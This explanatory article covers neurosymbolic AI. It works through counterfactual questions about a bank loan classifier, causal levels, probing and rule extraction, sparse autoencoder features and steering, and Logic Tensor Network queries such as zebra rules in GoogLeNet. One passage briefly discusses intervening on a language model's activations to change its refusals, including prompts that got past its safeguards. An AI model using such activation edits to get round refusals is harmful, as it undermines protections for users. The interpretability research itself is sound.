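# Asking a neural network what-if questions and correcting its training through symbols

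## What it means to ask a network a what-if question

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic systems, which work with explicit statements such as logical rules or causal diagrams. A neural network can learn to recognise a zebra or a risky loan from thousands of past cases, but it stores what it has learned as a mass of numbers that nobody can read. A rule such as "a striped animal of the horse family is a zebra" is easy to read, dispute and change, though somebody has to write it or find it first. Researchers extract symbolic descriptions from trained networks, and they also turn symbolic statements into constraints on further training. If a description matches the network, a person can use it to ask what the network would do if something were different. If they decide the answer is wrong, they can write the correction in the same language as the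 question.

A good deal hangs on what "different" means here, and a bank's loan model is a convenient place to see why.

### The loan classifier

Suppose a bank trains a network D to predict default. The input x is one application, which lists the applicant's salary, account balance, repayment record and months in the current job. The output D(x) is a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the applicant will fail to repay, and the bank refuses the loan when D(x) is 0.5 or more. Loan officers describe applicants in different terms, such as "stable income" or "late payments". These are concepts, which are properties that a person can name and that a network may or may not represent. A concept need not be a field on the form. For example, a stable income is a pattern across many months of salary.

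The bank has only numbers. The network's weights are the parameters that training adjusts and then leaves fixed. Its activations are the values that its units compute for a particular application, layer by layer: a₀ = x, a₁ = f₁(a₀), a₂ = f₂(a₁), and so on up to the last layer, which gives D(x). The training loss measures how far the predictions are from what happened. If D(x) = 0.7 and the applicant repaid, the loss under a common choice is −ln(1 − 0.7), or about 1.2. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the average loss.

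A loan officer who wants to know whether late payments decided a case can't find out from individual weights, activations or the loss. A single weight links one unit to another and has no meaning of its own in lending. An activation is specific to the applicant, but a concept may be spread over hundreds of activations, none of them labelled. The loss is even less informative, because two networks that make identical predictions on the training data have the same loss, even if one relies on late payments and the other on the applicant's postcode.

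### Input, inside and world

"What if her income were higher?" can be a question about the input. The bank changes the salary field, leaves every other field alone, and runs D again. This gives an exact answer about the network. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, notes that explanations such as "you would have received the loan if your income was higher" are always true of the model because they use the model's own predictions. They don't establish whether anyone could actually have the altered application.

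To ask a what-if question about the inside of the network, we keep the application as it is and change an activation. The form still lists three late payments, but we replace the activations that represent "late payments" with those typical of a clean record, and the later layers recompute. If D(x) barely changes, the decision did not depend on that concept. Deleting the late payments from the form would be a poor substitute, because the network might infer them from other information, such as a falling credit limit. To change the concept inside the network, we must first find which activations represent it.

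The world question also covers how the applicant's sex may have affected her life before she applied. Had she been a man, her recorded income, job history and savings might differ too. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives a small model of how this happens in lending. In the model, an applicant finds work if she is qualified and either the employer is unprejudiced or she is outside the group the employer is prejudiced against. A qualified woman who met an employer prejudiced against women therefore has no job. If her sex is changed in the model, she has a job, which also changes her chance of default.

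People confuse these questions easily, and the mistake can be expensive. If the form has no field for sex, the input question about sex is empty: there is nothing to change, so D(x) cannot change. A bank could truthfully report as much while the world question has a damning answer. (The demand that the decision come out the same in both worlds is counterfactual fairness.)

### Association, intervention, counterfactual

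The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts such questions into three kinds by how much one must know to answer them. Association is about which things tend to occur together. Intervention is about what happens when someone sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of what would normally determine it. A counterfactual is about what would have happened in the same case if one thing had been different.

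The arithmetic is easier with a simple rule in place of a network. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, use one in which the bank lends when salary + 5 × balance reaches $225,000. An applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the account. That makes 75,000 + 125,000 = 200,000, and the bank refuses. With the balance held fixed, the applicant would need a salary of $100,000. But in their example people save part of what they earn:

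balance = 0.3 × salary + U

Here U stands for everything else that affects the balance, such as thrift or a gift from a parent. Karimi and colleagues assume that no hidden cause affects both salary and balance. To show how the levels differ, we drop that assumption and suppose that family wealth raises both. Suppose also that U averages zero over all applicants but $4,000 among those who earn $85,000. We can then ask about a salary of $85,000 in each sense.

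| Level | Question | Balance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | What do applicants who earn $85,000 have, on average? | 25,500 + 4,000 = 29,500 | 232,500 |
| Intervention | What would applicants have, on average, if everyone's salary were set to $85,000? | 25,500 + 0 = 25,500 | 212,500 |
| Counterfactual | What would this applicant have had on $85,000? | 25,500 + 2,500 = 28,000 | 225,000 |

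The association overstates the effect of a raise because it attributes family money to the salary. The intervention removes that error, but it describes an average applicant, who falls short of the threshold. Only the counterfactual describes the applicant at the desk. That person just reaches the threshold with a 13 percent raise, whereas the answer to the input question was 33 percent.

The last row took three steps, which Kusner and colleagues, following Pearl, call abduction, action and prediction. Abduction infers the background U from the observations. The balance was 25,000 and 0.3 × 75,000 is 22,500, so U = 2,500. Action replaces whatever normally determines salary with the value 85,000. Prediction keeps this U and recomputes everything downstream of salary, so the balance becomes 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000. If the observations did not determine U exactly, abduction would give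 a probability distribution over U, and the answer would be a distribution too.

The result depends entirely on the equation for the balance, which is a claim about how people save and is not part of the bank's model. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, show that the advice can also fail in the other direction, by asking for too little. Their lender wants income to exceed spending by 1 unit, and the applicant has an income of 1 and spending of 0.5. The answer to the input question is that 0.5 more income is enough. Suppose, though, that each extra unit of income brings α units of extra spending. A raise of δ then leaves a gap of 0.5 + (1 − α)δ, so the applicant needs δ = 1/(2(1 − α)). That is 1 unit when α = 0.5, twice the advised amount, and no raise is enough when α is 1 or more.

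The bank can sometimes learn the right equations from data, but another example from Plečko and colleagues shows a hard limit. Let X be 0 or 1 and U a random quantity distributed symmetrically around zero. In one model, W = X + U. The other is identical except that W = 1 − U when X = 1. Since U and −U are equally likely, the models agree on every observation and on every experiment that sets X. Suppose a person has X = 0 and W = −0.5, so U = −0.5. If X had been 1, W would have been 0.5 under the first model and 1.5 under the second. With a threshold of 1, the bank would have refused this person under the first model and accepted them under the second, and no randomised trial of X, however large, can show which model is right.

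A counterfactual about a past refusal also doesn't guarantee the outcome of the next application. Plečko and colleagues compare reapplying to resitting an exam, where the student's ability carries over but sleep and stress do not. An applicant who returns next year earning $85,000 may no longer have a U of 2,500.

The same levels apply to questions about the inside of a network, and are just as easy to confuse there. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a layer's activations predict refusal, the evidence is associational. It does not show that the layer produces refusal, since an earlier layer might drive both the activations and the refusal. Overwriting the activations and measuring how the refusal rate changes is an intervention, which supports a claim about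 the prompts tested. A counterfactual question is which change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that got past its safeguards.

In the loan classifier, a probe, which is a small classifier trained to read a concept from internal activity, can therefore find "late payments" in a layer even if nothing later in the network uses it. If the network is deterministic, counterfactuals about D have an advantage over counterfactuals about people. The application and the weights fix every activation, so abduction is trivial and one can simply run the edited computation. It remains uncertain whether the edited activations represented "late payments" and only that. Joshi and colleagues hold that neither verbal descriptions of a feature nor interventions on it determine its meaning precisely, and that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable without controlled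 supervision.

### The neurosymbolic cycle

The network's answers are of limited use to the loan officer if nothing is done with them. The neurosymbolic cycle is a proposal for using them. In d'Avila Garcez's version (2025, *Neurosymbolic AI*), one extracts symbolic knowledge from a partly trained network, reasons formally about it, and puts the consolidated knowledge back before training continues. *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Interactive Learning and Conceptual Grounding* (Wagner and d'Avila Garcez, 2021) had already included a user in the cycle. The network trains on data, and the user queries it in logic and accepts or rejects the answers. The user's revisions become constraints on the next round of training, and the user decides when to stop.

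In the bank example, the officer might find after the first round of training that the rule LatePayments(x) → HighRisk(x) holds for nearly every applicant x. The predicates LatePayments and HighRisk represent a concept and an output in logic. If the officer thinks the rule is too harsh on people with a stable income, they might add a rule that exempts them, train D further, and query it again.

Mileo (2023), in *Towards a Neuro-Symbolic Cycle for Human-centered Explainability*, divides the loop into five phases and adds a step in which someone checks the extracted knowledge against common sense and domain knowledge before anyone bases explanations on it. Mileo also feeds the result into an untrained network, whereas Wagner and d'Avila Garcez continue training from the saved parameters. This difference reflects Mileo's objection that adding a rule to the loss buries the rule's structure in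 the parameters again, so the new network is no easier to explain than the old one.

Extraction is the oldest part of the cycle. At a 1994 conference, Thrun presented a method for extracting if-then rules from neural networks, with tests on a robot arm. In *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks* (2001), d'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay described a method that could also capture nonmonotonic rules, whose conclusions further facts can overturn. They proved the method sound and reported very high fidelity, which is the share of cases in which an extracted description gives the same output as the network. On larger networks, fidelity is usually all one can get, because the computation needed for soundness tends to grow exponentially.

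Pearl had written that machine learning is confined to association. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020) replied that this holds at most for networks without a symbolic description. They compared the cycle to a compiler, which turns knowledge into a network, and a decompiler, which recovers knowledge from it. They argued that once a network has a description of the form "if A then B", there is no reason to doubt that one can ask it what-if questions, and that the extraction algorithm already queries the network much as an intervention does.

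The reply holds for fewer questions than it seems to. Take the rule LatePayments(x) → HighRisk(x) and ask what happens without late payments. The rule doesn't answer this, since it covers only applicants who have them. We also need the converse, and d'Avila Garcez does list "is B true only if A?" among the questions to put to a network. Interventions raise another problem. If we learn that an applicant is not high-risk, we can infer from the rule that there were no late payments. But if somebody forces the output to "low risk", the activity for late payments stays the same, because it is upstream of the output. A description fit for interventions must therefore also record which values are computed from which. We know that order inside a network, but not in the world, and d'Avila Garcez concedes that extraction "only seeks to make sense of the network", with no guarantee that repeated cycles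 will approach reality. An extracted rule can therefore help with input and inside questions, but the woman who asks how she would be treated as a man still needs a causal model of hiring and pay.

Size is another obstacle. D'Avila Garcez calls extraction from networks as large as today's language models daunting, if not impossible, and recommends working on small parts of a network while it trains.

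### The RAIL scales

The latest step in this history is a vocabulary for comparing systems. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) describes any system by its position on four scales. The paper has seventeen authors and grew out of a seminar in November 2025.

| Scale | What it describes | Positions, from one end to the other |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | How explicit the inference steps are | Implicit, by similarity of patterns; built into the network's structure and weights; a blend of neural and symbolic; explicit, with symbols; formal logic |
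| Assurances | What one can promise about behaviour | Requires external validation; relaxed constraints; mixed constraint handling; verified after training; verified by design |
| Interfacing | What people and system can exchange | Pure embeddings (unlabelled vectors); weakly structured; mixed; structured symbolic; pure symbolic representations |
| Learning | What shapes the system's behaviour | No learning; data only; knowledge-guided; bidirectional; continual neurosymbolic learning |

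The bank's newly trained network is at the neural end of the first three scales and learns only from data. Adding an officer's rule to the training loss would move it to relaxed constraints, which training encourages but doesn't guarantee, and to knowledge-guided learning. The scales are qualitative, so they sort systems without giving them numerical scores.

Interfacing matters most for what-if questions, and Chiatti and colleagues observe that it often works well in only one direction. A mathematician can give a new lemma to AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, but cannot find out why it proposes a lemma of its own. Similarly, a loan officer would be able to correct a classifier with this limitation but not see what needed correcting. They also warn that symbolic representations people can read exactly may be difficult to use in gradient-based training.

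Researchers disagree about how much of AI the word "neurosymbolic" should cover. Chiatti and colleagues apply it widely, even to language models that call outside programs. *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, by Mättas, Järv and Tammet, reserves it for systems in which symbolic structures with well-defined semantics take a direct part in learning or inference. The loan classifier with a rule in its loss fits both definitions. D'Avila Garcez co-wrote the 2001, 2020, 2021 and 2026 papers, so this history is partly an account of one research programme by its own members.

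In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to AI Alignment*, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2024) argue that almost all explanation methods give people no way to act on what they find. A bank that discovers an unwanted dependence on postcode can collect more data and retrain, but this may not remove the dependence and may erase things the network had learned correctly. With a symbolic description, they argue, people can use the finding to steer the next round of training. In the loan officer's case, this works only if "late payments" names something D computes, the extracted rule matches D's behaviour, and retraining changes that behaviour in the way the officer meant. A network can also satisfy a new rule by changing what it counts as a late payment.

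## Giving names to what a network represents

To ask what late payments contribute to D's decisions, we first have to specify which computation in D the symbol LatePayments refers to. This link, called the symbol's grounding, takes an application x and returns a truth value for LatePayments(x), from 0 to 1, based on the network's activity.

*Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024) reviews 132 methods for extracting symbolic knowledge from trained models and 117 for injecting it. To ground a symbol with a probe, a person chooses a concept and then looks for activity in the network that matches it. Rule extraction can instead start from the network's own units, and a person then works out what each unit responds to.

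### Training a probe

A linear probe reads a concept from a weighted sum of a layer's activations. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez trained four of them on GoogLeNet, an image classifier that they wanted to question about zebras. The concepts were stripes, dots, zigzags and membership of the horse family. For each one they took 150 images that show the concept, from a labelled collection called Broden, and as many that don't. They ran the images through GoogLeNet and recorded the activations f(x) at one layer. Training then finds weights w and an offset b that separate the two groups:

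Striped(x) = σ(w · f(x) + b)

Here σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training the probe changes only w and b, so GoogLeNet behaves as before. The examples do not have to come from the network's original task, so a bank could probe for any concept it can find examples of.

Suppose a layer of D has only two units, with activations a₁ and a₂. The average activations are (3, 1) for applicants with late payments and (1, 2) for the rest. The simplest choice of w is the difference between these averages, (2, −1), which gives each applicant the score 2a₁ − a₂. The average score is 5 in the first group and 0 in the second, so b = −2.5 puts the boundary halfway between them. A new applicant with activations (2.5, 1) has a score of 4, so LatePayments(x) = σ(4 − 2.5) = σ(1.5), or about 0.82.

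The predicate gets its meaning entirely from the examples. If most of the late payers in the bank's sample are also young, the probe may pick up age. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe a similar problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in a language model, where the apparent meaning of a neuron depended on the dataset they used to look for it.

### Present in the network, or used by it

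If the probe does well on new applicants, the layer contains information about late payments that a weighted sum can extract. This alone is a modest finding, because the application form also contains that information, so a probe on a₀ would succeed before D had computed anything. Later layers may also not use the information.

For example, suppose the rest of D depends on the two-unit layer only through the sum a₁ + 2a₂. The sum is 3 + 2 = 5 for the average late payer and 1 + 4 = 5 for the average applicant without late payments. The probe separates the groups easily, but the difference it relies on has no effect on the decision.

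One way to test whether a network uses a concept is to measure how sensitive its output is to that concept. In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues named w the concept activation vector and calculated how fast an output changes as the activations move slightly in its direction. In the example, a small step t along (2, −1) changes a₁ + 2a₂ by 2t − 2t = 0, so the decision is not sensitive to late payments at this layer. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez adapted Kim's method but took the probe's output directly as a truth value. A high value of Striped(x) is therefore evidence that the concept is present, but not that the network uses it.

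### Extracting rules from the network's own units

Some extraction methods treat the network as a black box and relate its inputs to its outputs. Their rules are no help with questions about the inside. ERIC, which Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020), in *ERIC*, designed for convolutional networks, produces rules about internal units instead. The layers of such a network contain kernels, small filters that pass over the image. Each kernel outputs a grid of activations that record where its pattern occurs and how strongly. The method has five steps:

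1. For each image, add up the absolute values in the kernel's grid.
2. Compare the total with the kernel's average over the training images. The kernel counts as true if the total is higher and as false otherwise. A grid of 0.2, 0, 1.1 and 0.7 adds up to 2.0, so with an average of 1.5 the kernel is true.
3. Fit a decision tree that predicts the network's output from these truth values. The tree has to reproduce the network's own answers, including the wrong ones.
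4. Turn each path through the tree into a rule, and simplify. For example, A ∧ B → C and A ∧ ¬B → C become A → C.
5. Look at the ten training images that activate each remaining kernel most strongly, and give the kernel a name.

Townsend and colleagues tried this on networks that classify photographs of roads. For a network that distinguishes desert roads, forest roads and streets, the method produced 25 rules that use only 33 of the layer's 512 kernels. One rule was LW ∧ ¬SG → street, which the researchers rewrote as Crowd ∧ ¬Grass → street after looking at the images. The rule wouldn't be a good way to recognise streets in general, but it works well enough when the only alternatives are deserts and forests.

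The last step leaves room for doubt. Three kernels responded mainly to streets, and the researchers could tell them apart as walls, cars and crowds. The images for another kernel had no obvious common feature. Two had cars in the centre, one had a lake and one had planks of wood, and the researchers chose the name "TreesMisc". The rules work equally well whatever the kernels are called, so their success isn't evidence that the names are right.

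### Accuracy and fidelity

In one of the test photographs, people stand on a forest road with no grass in view. The network classified it as a street, and so did the rule about crowds. The rule is wrong about the photograph but right about the network, and extraction methods have a separate measure for each. If R(x) is the answer the rules give, D(x) the network's decision and y the true answer, then

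accuracy = share of cases in which R(x) = y

fidelity = share of cases in which R(x) = D(x)

Suppose the bank has extracted the rule that applicants with late payments are high-risk and all others are low-risk. It checks the rule on ten past applicants. The table also records whether another lender had cut each applicant's credit limit.

| Applicant | Late payments | Limit cut | Rule | Network | Outcome |
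|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | high | high | defaulted |
| 2 | yes | yes | high | high | defaulted |
| 3 | yes | yes | high | high | defaulted |
| 4 | yes | yes | high | high | repaid |
| 5 | yes | no | high | low | repaid |
| 6 | no | no | low | low | repaid |
| 7 | no | no | low | low | repaid |
| 8 | no | no | low | low | repaid |
| 9 | no | no | low | low | defaulted |
| 10 | no | no | low | low | repaid |

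The rule differs from the network only on applicant 5, so its fidelity is 90 percent. It is wrong about applicants 4, 5 and 9, so its accuracy is 70 percent. The network is wrong about 4 and 9, so its accuracy is 80 percent. The shared mistakes on 4 and 9 count in the rule's favour when the aim is to understand the network.

Rules can be as accurate as a network without having high fidelity, which is how often they give the same answer as the network. On desert roads, forest roads and highways, Townsend and colleagues measured a test accuracy of 81.5 percent for the network and 81.4 percent for the rules. If the two had never made a mistake on the same photograph, they would have disagreed on 37 percent of the photographs. Knowing both accuracy and fidelity can also show whether the network or the rules were right when they disagreed. In a study of chest X-rays, Ngan, Phelan and colleagues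 (2023), in *Closing the Neural-Symbolic Cycle*, extracted rules with 98.2 percent fidelity and 94.5 percent accuracy from a network with 96.2 percent accuracy. There were only two possible answers, so the network must have been right in nearly every case where the rules disagreed with it.

High fidelity still doesn't show that the rules will predict how the network responds to a change. The network's outputs in the table also perfectly fit a different rule, that an applicant is high-risk if the credit limit was cut. Suppose D actually computes this rule, and we clear the late payments of applicants 1 to 4 without changing the credit limit. The extracted rule then predicts low risk for all four, but D still outputs high risk. Fidelity falls from 90 percent on the original data to zero on these changed cases.

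The two rules are hard to tell apart because late payments and credit cuts nearly always occur together. A thousand more applicants with the same pattern wouldn't help much, since fidelity is an average over the kinds of cases in the sample. A what-if question separates things that normally occur together, so it concerns cases that the sample hardly covers. *Symbols and Neurons*, a 2026 review of 273 studies by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, gives a related warning that when the data shift, extracted rules may become after-the-fact rationalisations and need to be extracted again.

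Thresholds can also hide a response. If a kernel's total rises from 2.0 to 4.0 and its threshold is 1.5, the kernel stays true, so the rules give the same answer even if the network's output changes. The remedy in both cases is to make the change, run the network and the rules again, and measure fidelity on the results. For changes inside the network, the usual tool is the interchange intervention, which replaces part of the network's activity on one input with its activity on another.

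### Labelled features in language models

Language models represent more concepts than a layer has units, so a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to separate them. Jørgensen and Hansen describe it as a set of linear probes without known labels. It converts a layer's activations x into a much longer list z, and then tries to rebuild x from z:

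z = σ(xW₁ + b₁)

x̂ = zW₂ + b₂

In this case σ sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀, where the first term is the error in rebuilding x and the second counts the nonzero entries of z. The autoencoders that Jørgensen and Hansen used have about 131,000 entries, of which only ten or so are active at a time. Each entry is a feature. Its weights in W₁ determine when it is active, and its row in W₂ is the direction it adds to the activations. To label the features, researchers usually have another language model describe the texts that activate each one.

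*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared labelled features with simpler methods on 500 concepts, using two sizes of Google's open model Gemma 2. In the detection test, each method scored texts for the presence of a concept. Some texts without the concept contained a related word in another sense. A method's detection score is the chance that it scores a text with the concept higher than one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. In the steering test, the researchers pushed the model's activations in the concept's direction while it carried out an instruction. Another model gave the output separate ratings from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is low if any one of them is low.

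| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Asking a model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The linear probe was among the best detectors but hardly steered the model. Perhaps the model makes little use of what the probe finds, or the best weights for detecting a concept may be the wrong ones for producing it. Suppose one unit carries the concept plus some noise, and a second unit carries only the same noise. The best detector subtracts the second from the first. Steering in that direction also changes the second unit, which has nothing to do with the concept. The difference between averages would leave the second unit out. In the benchmark, this method steered more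 than twice as well as the probe and had almost the same detection score.

Detection also worked well without looking inside the model. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so a high score here is weak evidence that the model represents anything more abstract than vocabulary.

Much of the trouble with the autoencoder features was in their names. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose a feature for each concept, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. Jørgensen and Hansen had more success with labels based on the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They labelled a feature "baseball", for example, if it was active through much of a post mainly when the post had that tag. Features chosen this way steered Gemma 2 about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that scores about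 0.6 on the benchmark, but not as well as prompting.

Jørgensen and Hansen also filtered for features that directly affect the output, but the results were nearly as good without the filter. They were surprised that a feature that merely correlated with a tag could often produce the topic too. However, they tested only the 50 best matches from each forum and left out rare tags. Their results show that some features deserve their names, but a loan officer with a particular concept in mind would need more than that.

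### Choosing concepts, layers and rules

Someone who already has labelled examples of a concept has little reason to use a sparse autoencoder to detect it. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data, first from five ordinary methods and then from those five plus probes built on autoencoder features. With plenty of balanced data, they chose the autoencoder probes in 14 tasks, and average test performance dropped slightly. Adding these probes also gave no overall advantage when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong. When the test texts differed from the training texts, such as by being in another language, ordinary probes often did better.

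A fixed list of concepts can miss something the network relies on. Autoencoders and ERIC can reveal what is missing, but a person or another model then has to name it. Jørgensen and Hansen also cite work by Paulo and Belrose in which autoencoders trained on the same data learned different features. Concept bottleneck models avoid the search by making the network predict named concepts first and decide from those. Research has moved towards building symbols in from the start. Stan and colleagues counted 123 studies of systems with built-in symbolic reasoning and 79 of extraction after training.

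The choice of layer affects both reading and steering. In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020) searched each layer for rules and often found none in the inner layers that were both simple and accurate. At the final layer, rules that mention as few as 3 of 128 units often matched the network more than 99 percent of the time. Townsend and colleagues also got their best results from the last convolutional layer. When they extracted rules from several layers at once, accuracy fell and the number of conditions grew exponentially. Steering can work better at an earlier layer. In the larger Gemma model, the difference between averages detected concepts almost as well at layer 31 as at layer 20 (0.921 against 0.955), but its steering score at layer 31 was only half its score at layer 20.

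More rules usually mean higher fidelity and harder reading. Odense and d'Avila Garcez make this trade-off explicit by looking for the rule R with the lowest value of

E(R) + βC(R)

where E is the share of cases in which the rule and the network disagree, C measures the rule's complexity, and β determines how much complexity counts. Their rules have the form "at least M of these N conditions hold". Written out as ordinary if-then rules, this takes M conditions for every way of choosing M from N. For one unit in an image network, the most accurate rule they found was 5-of-13, which comes to 5 × 1,287 = 6,435 conditions. A 3-of-4 rule needs only 12 and had about 1.7 times the error. A single condition had about five times the error.

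A person may find "any 5 of these 13" much easier to follow than the logically equivalent 6,435 conditions. Stan and colleagues therefore hold that writing a rule in symbols doesn't guarantee that people will understand it, and that notation, length and choice of names all matter. The 25 rules for desert roads, forest roads and streets contain 127 conditions, about five each. Only tests with people could show whether a loan officer can work with that many, and Stan and colleagues found few such tests in the literature.

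## Asking in logic what the network has learned

Once a loan officer has predicates for "late payments" and "high risk", they can ask whether the network D treats every late payer as high-risk. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez answer such questions with Logic Tensor Networks (LTN), a framework that computes how true a logical formula is for a given set of cases. The answer is a truth value that depends on both the network and the cases chosen.

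### From predicates to a truth value

In ordinary logic a statement is either true or false. A probe returns a number in between, so LTN needs versions of "and", "not" and "if" that work on numbers. The table gives the versions that *Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) generally uses, where u and v are the truth values of A and B.

| Formula | Truth value |
|---|---|
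| not A | 1 − u |
| A and B | uv |
| A or B | u + v − uv |
| if A then B | 1 − u + uv |
| for all x, A(x) | 1 − (mean of (1 − u)^p)^(1/p) |

When u and v are exactly 0 or 1, the first four give the same answers as ordinary logic. For values in between, a rule's value falls short of 1 by u(1 − v), which is large only if the condition is nearly true and the conclusion nearly false. For an applicant with LatePayments(x) = 0.82 and HighRisk(x) = 0.70, the rule LatePayments(x) → HighRisk(x) has the value 1 − 0.82 + 0.82 × 0.70, or about 0.75.

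"For all" combines the values for the individual cases. It takes each case's shortfall from 1, raises it to the power p, averages the results, undoes the power and subtracts the result from 1. With p = 1 this is the plain average. A higher p gives more weight to the worst cases, and as p grows the result approaches the lowest value. If a formula has the value 1 for one applicant and 0.5 for another, "for all" comes to 0.75 with p = 1, 0.65 with p = 2 and 0.56 with p = 5. Badreddine and colleagues treat p as a setting for how strict "all" is, and allow a different p for each formula.

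Papers on LTN don't all use this formula. *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Fairness in AI*, an earlier paper by Wagner and d'Avila Garcez on lending and other decisions, defines "for all" as (mean of u^p)^(1/p), where a higher p gives more weight to the best cases. With p = 5, the same two applicants score 0.88 under this definition. A reader needs to know the formula as well as p to tell whether a query was strict or lenient.

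Badreddine and colleagues describe a formula's truth value as the system's degree of confidence in it, which is easy to mistake for a probability or a share of cases. Suppose a classifier gives every applicant who later defaults a risk of 0.6 and everyone else 0.4. With a cut-off of 0.5 it classifies every applicant correctly, but "every defaulter is high-risk" has a truth value of only 0.6. Even "if A then A", which no case could violate, has a truth value of 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 when A's truth value is 0.5. A middling score may therefore reflect predicate values near 0.5 rather than exceptions to the formula.

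### The zebra queries

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez tried the method on GoogLeNet, using the network's own zebra output as one predicate and their probes for stripes and the horse family as others. In *Reasoning About What Has Been Learned*, Wagner (2022) reports using the "if" and "and" from the table, with p set to 2. Wagner used a probe only if it met an accuracy threshold of 0.85 in telling examples of its concept from other images, and ran the queries on images that the probes had not trained on.

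One query was whether every zebra is striped:

∀x: Zebra(x) → Striped(x)

Wagner compared the truth values for three concepts with Kim's sensitivity scores, using probes at nine layers of the network and 30 test images of zebras. The sensitivity scores varied a good deal across layers, while the truth values stayed stable. Wagner counts this as an advantage of the logical method, but a stable truth value may only mean that a probe can find stripes at every layer.

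Wagner and d'Avila Garcez also say that this query gives insight into how important stripes are for the zebra output. But the query measures only association, so a network that recognised zebras by their manes could satisfy the rule just as well.

The query with the best-known answer combined two concepts:

∀x: HorseFamily(x) ∧ Striped(x) → Zebra(x)

It had a truth value of 0.98 across 3,000 images from ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used to train GoogLeNet. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez concluded that the network classifies any horse-like object with stripes as a zebra.

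Whether that follows depends on which images they used. The 2021 paper, Wagner's thesis and the 2024 article all give the number of images, 3,000, and their source, but don't identify the images or state how many showed a striped or horse-like animal. A reviewer of the 2024 article asked whether the examples behind the logic were images. In *NAI Review Revision*, Wagner (2024) replied by pointing to a fuller description of Broden, the collection that supplied the examples for the probes.

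### How pictures of cars can support a rule about zebras

To see why the missing detail matters, suppose we query the same rule on four images: a typical zebra, a striped horse-like animal that the network does not classify as a zebra, and two cars.

| Image | Condition: horse-like and striped | Conclusion: zebra | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.955 |
| Exception | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.108 |
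| Car | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.980 |
| Car | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.980 |

The cars satisfy the rule better than the zebra does. They are not striped horses, so they cannot violate a rule about striped horses, and the formula for "if" gives them almost full marks. The overall truth value therefore depends on how many of them we include:

| Images | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra and exception only | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
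| With 2 cars | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| With 98 cars | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.64 |

The rule scores 0.97 on a hundred images with p = 1, even though the network breaks it on one of the two animals it applies to. A higher p helps but does not solve the problem, because enough cars would bring the score close to 1 for any fixed p.

This problem is related to the raven paradox, which Wagner discusses in connection with training. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", so a white shoe seems to be evidence about ravens. It is debatable whether the shoe is very weak evidence or none at all, but an LTN average gives it as much weight as a raven.

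With p = 2 and the formula in the table, a truth value of 0.98 over 3,000 images allows about one outright exception. If every image showed a zebra, that would be one failure in 3,000, which is excellent. But ImageNet's standard training set has 1,000 classes, so an even sample of 3,000 images would contain about three images of zebras. One failure among those three would also give 0.98, and failing on all three would still give 0.97.

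Another of their queries suggests that the images were not always an even sample. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez considered a stricter rule, which they later trained the network to obey:

∀x: HorseFamily(x) ∧ Striped(x) ∧ ¬BlackAndWhite(x) → ¬Zebra(x)

Before that training, the rule's truth value was 0.09. A rule can only score this low if its condition is close to true for most of the images. Images of cars would have pushed the score towards 1, as would images of ordinary zebras, which are black and white. The 0.09 must therefore come from a set consisting mainly of images that the probes classified as striped, horse-like and coloured, or perhaps from a single photograph. It can't come from a cross-section of ImageNet, but that doesn't show which images produced the 0.98.

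Sometimes the answers to several queries on the same images give a better idea of what the images were. Wagner also queried a classifier built on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, about 2,000 images from ImageNet:

| Rule | Truth value |
|---|---|
| Machine ∧ concrete floor ∧ boxes → factory | 0.97 |
| Factory → machine | 0.92 |
| Factory → concrete floor | 0.86 |
| Factory → boxes | 0.46 |

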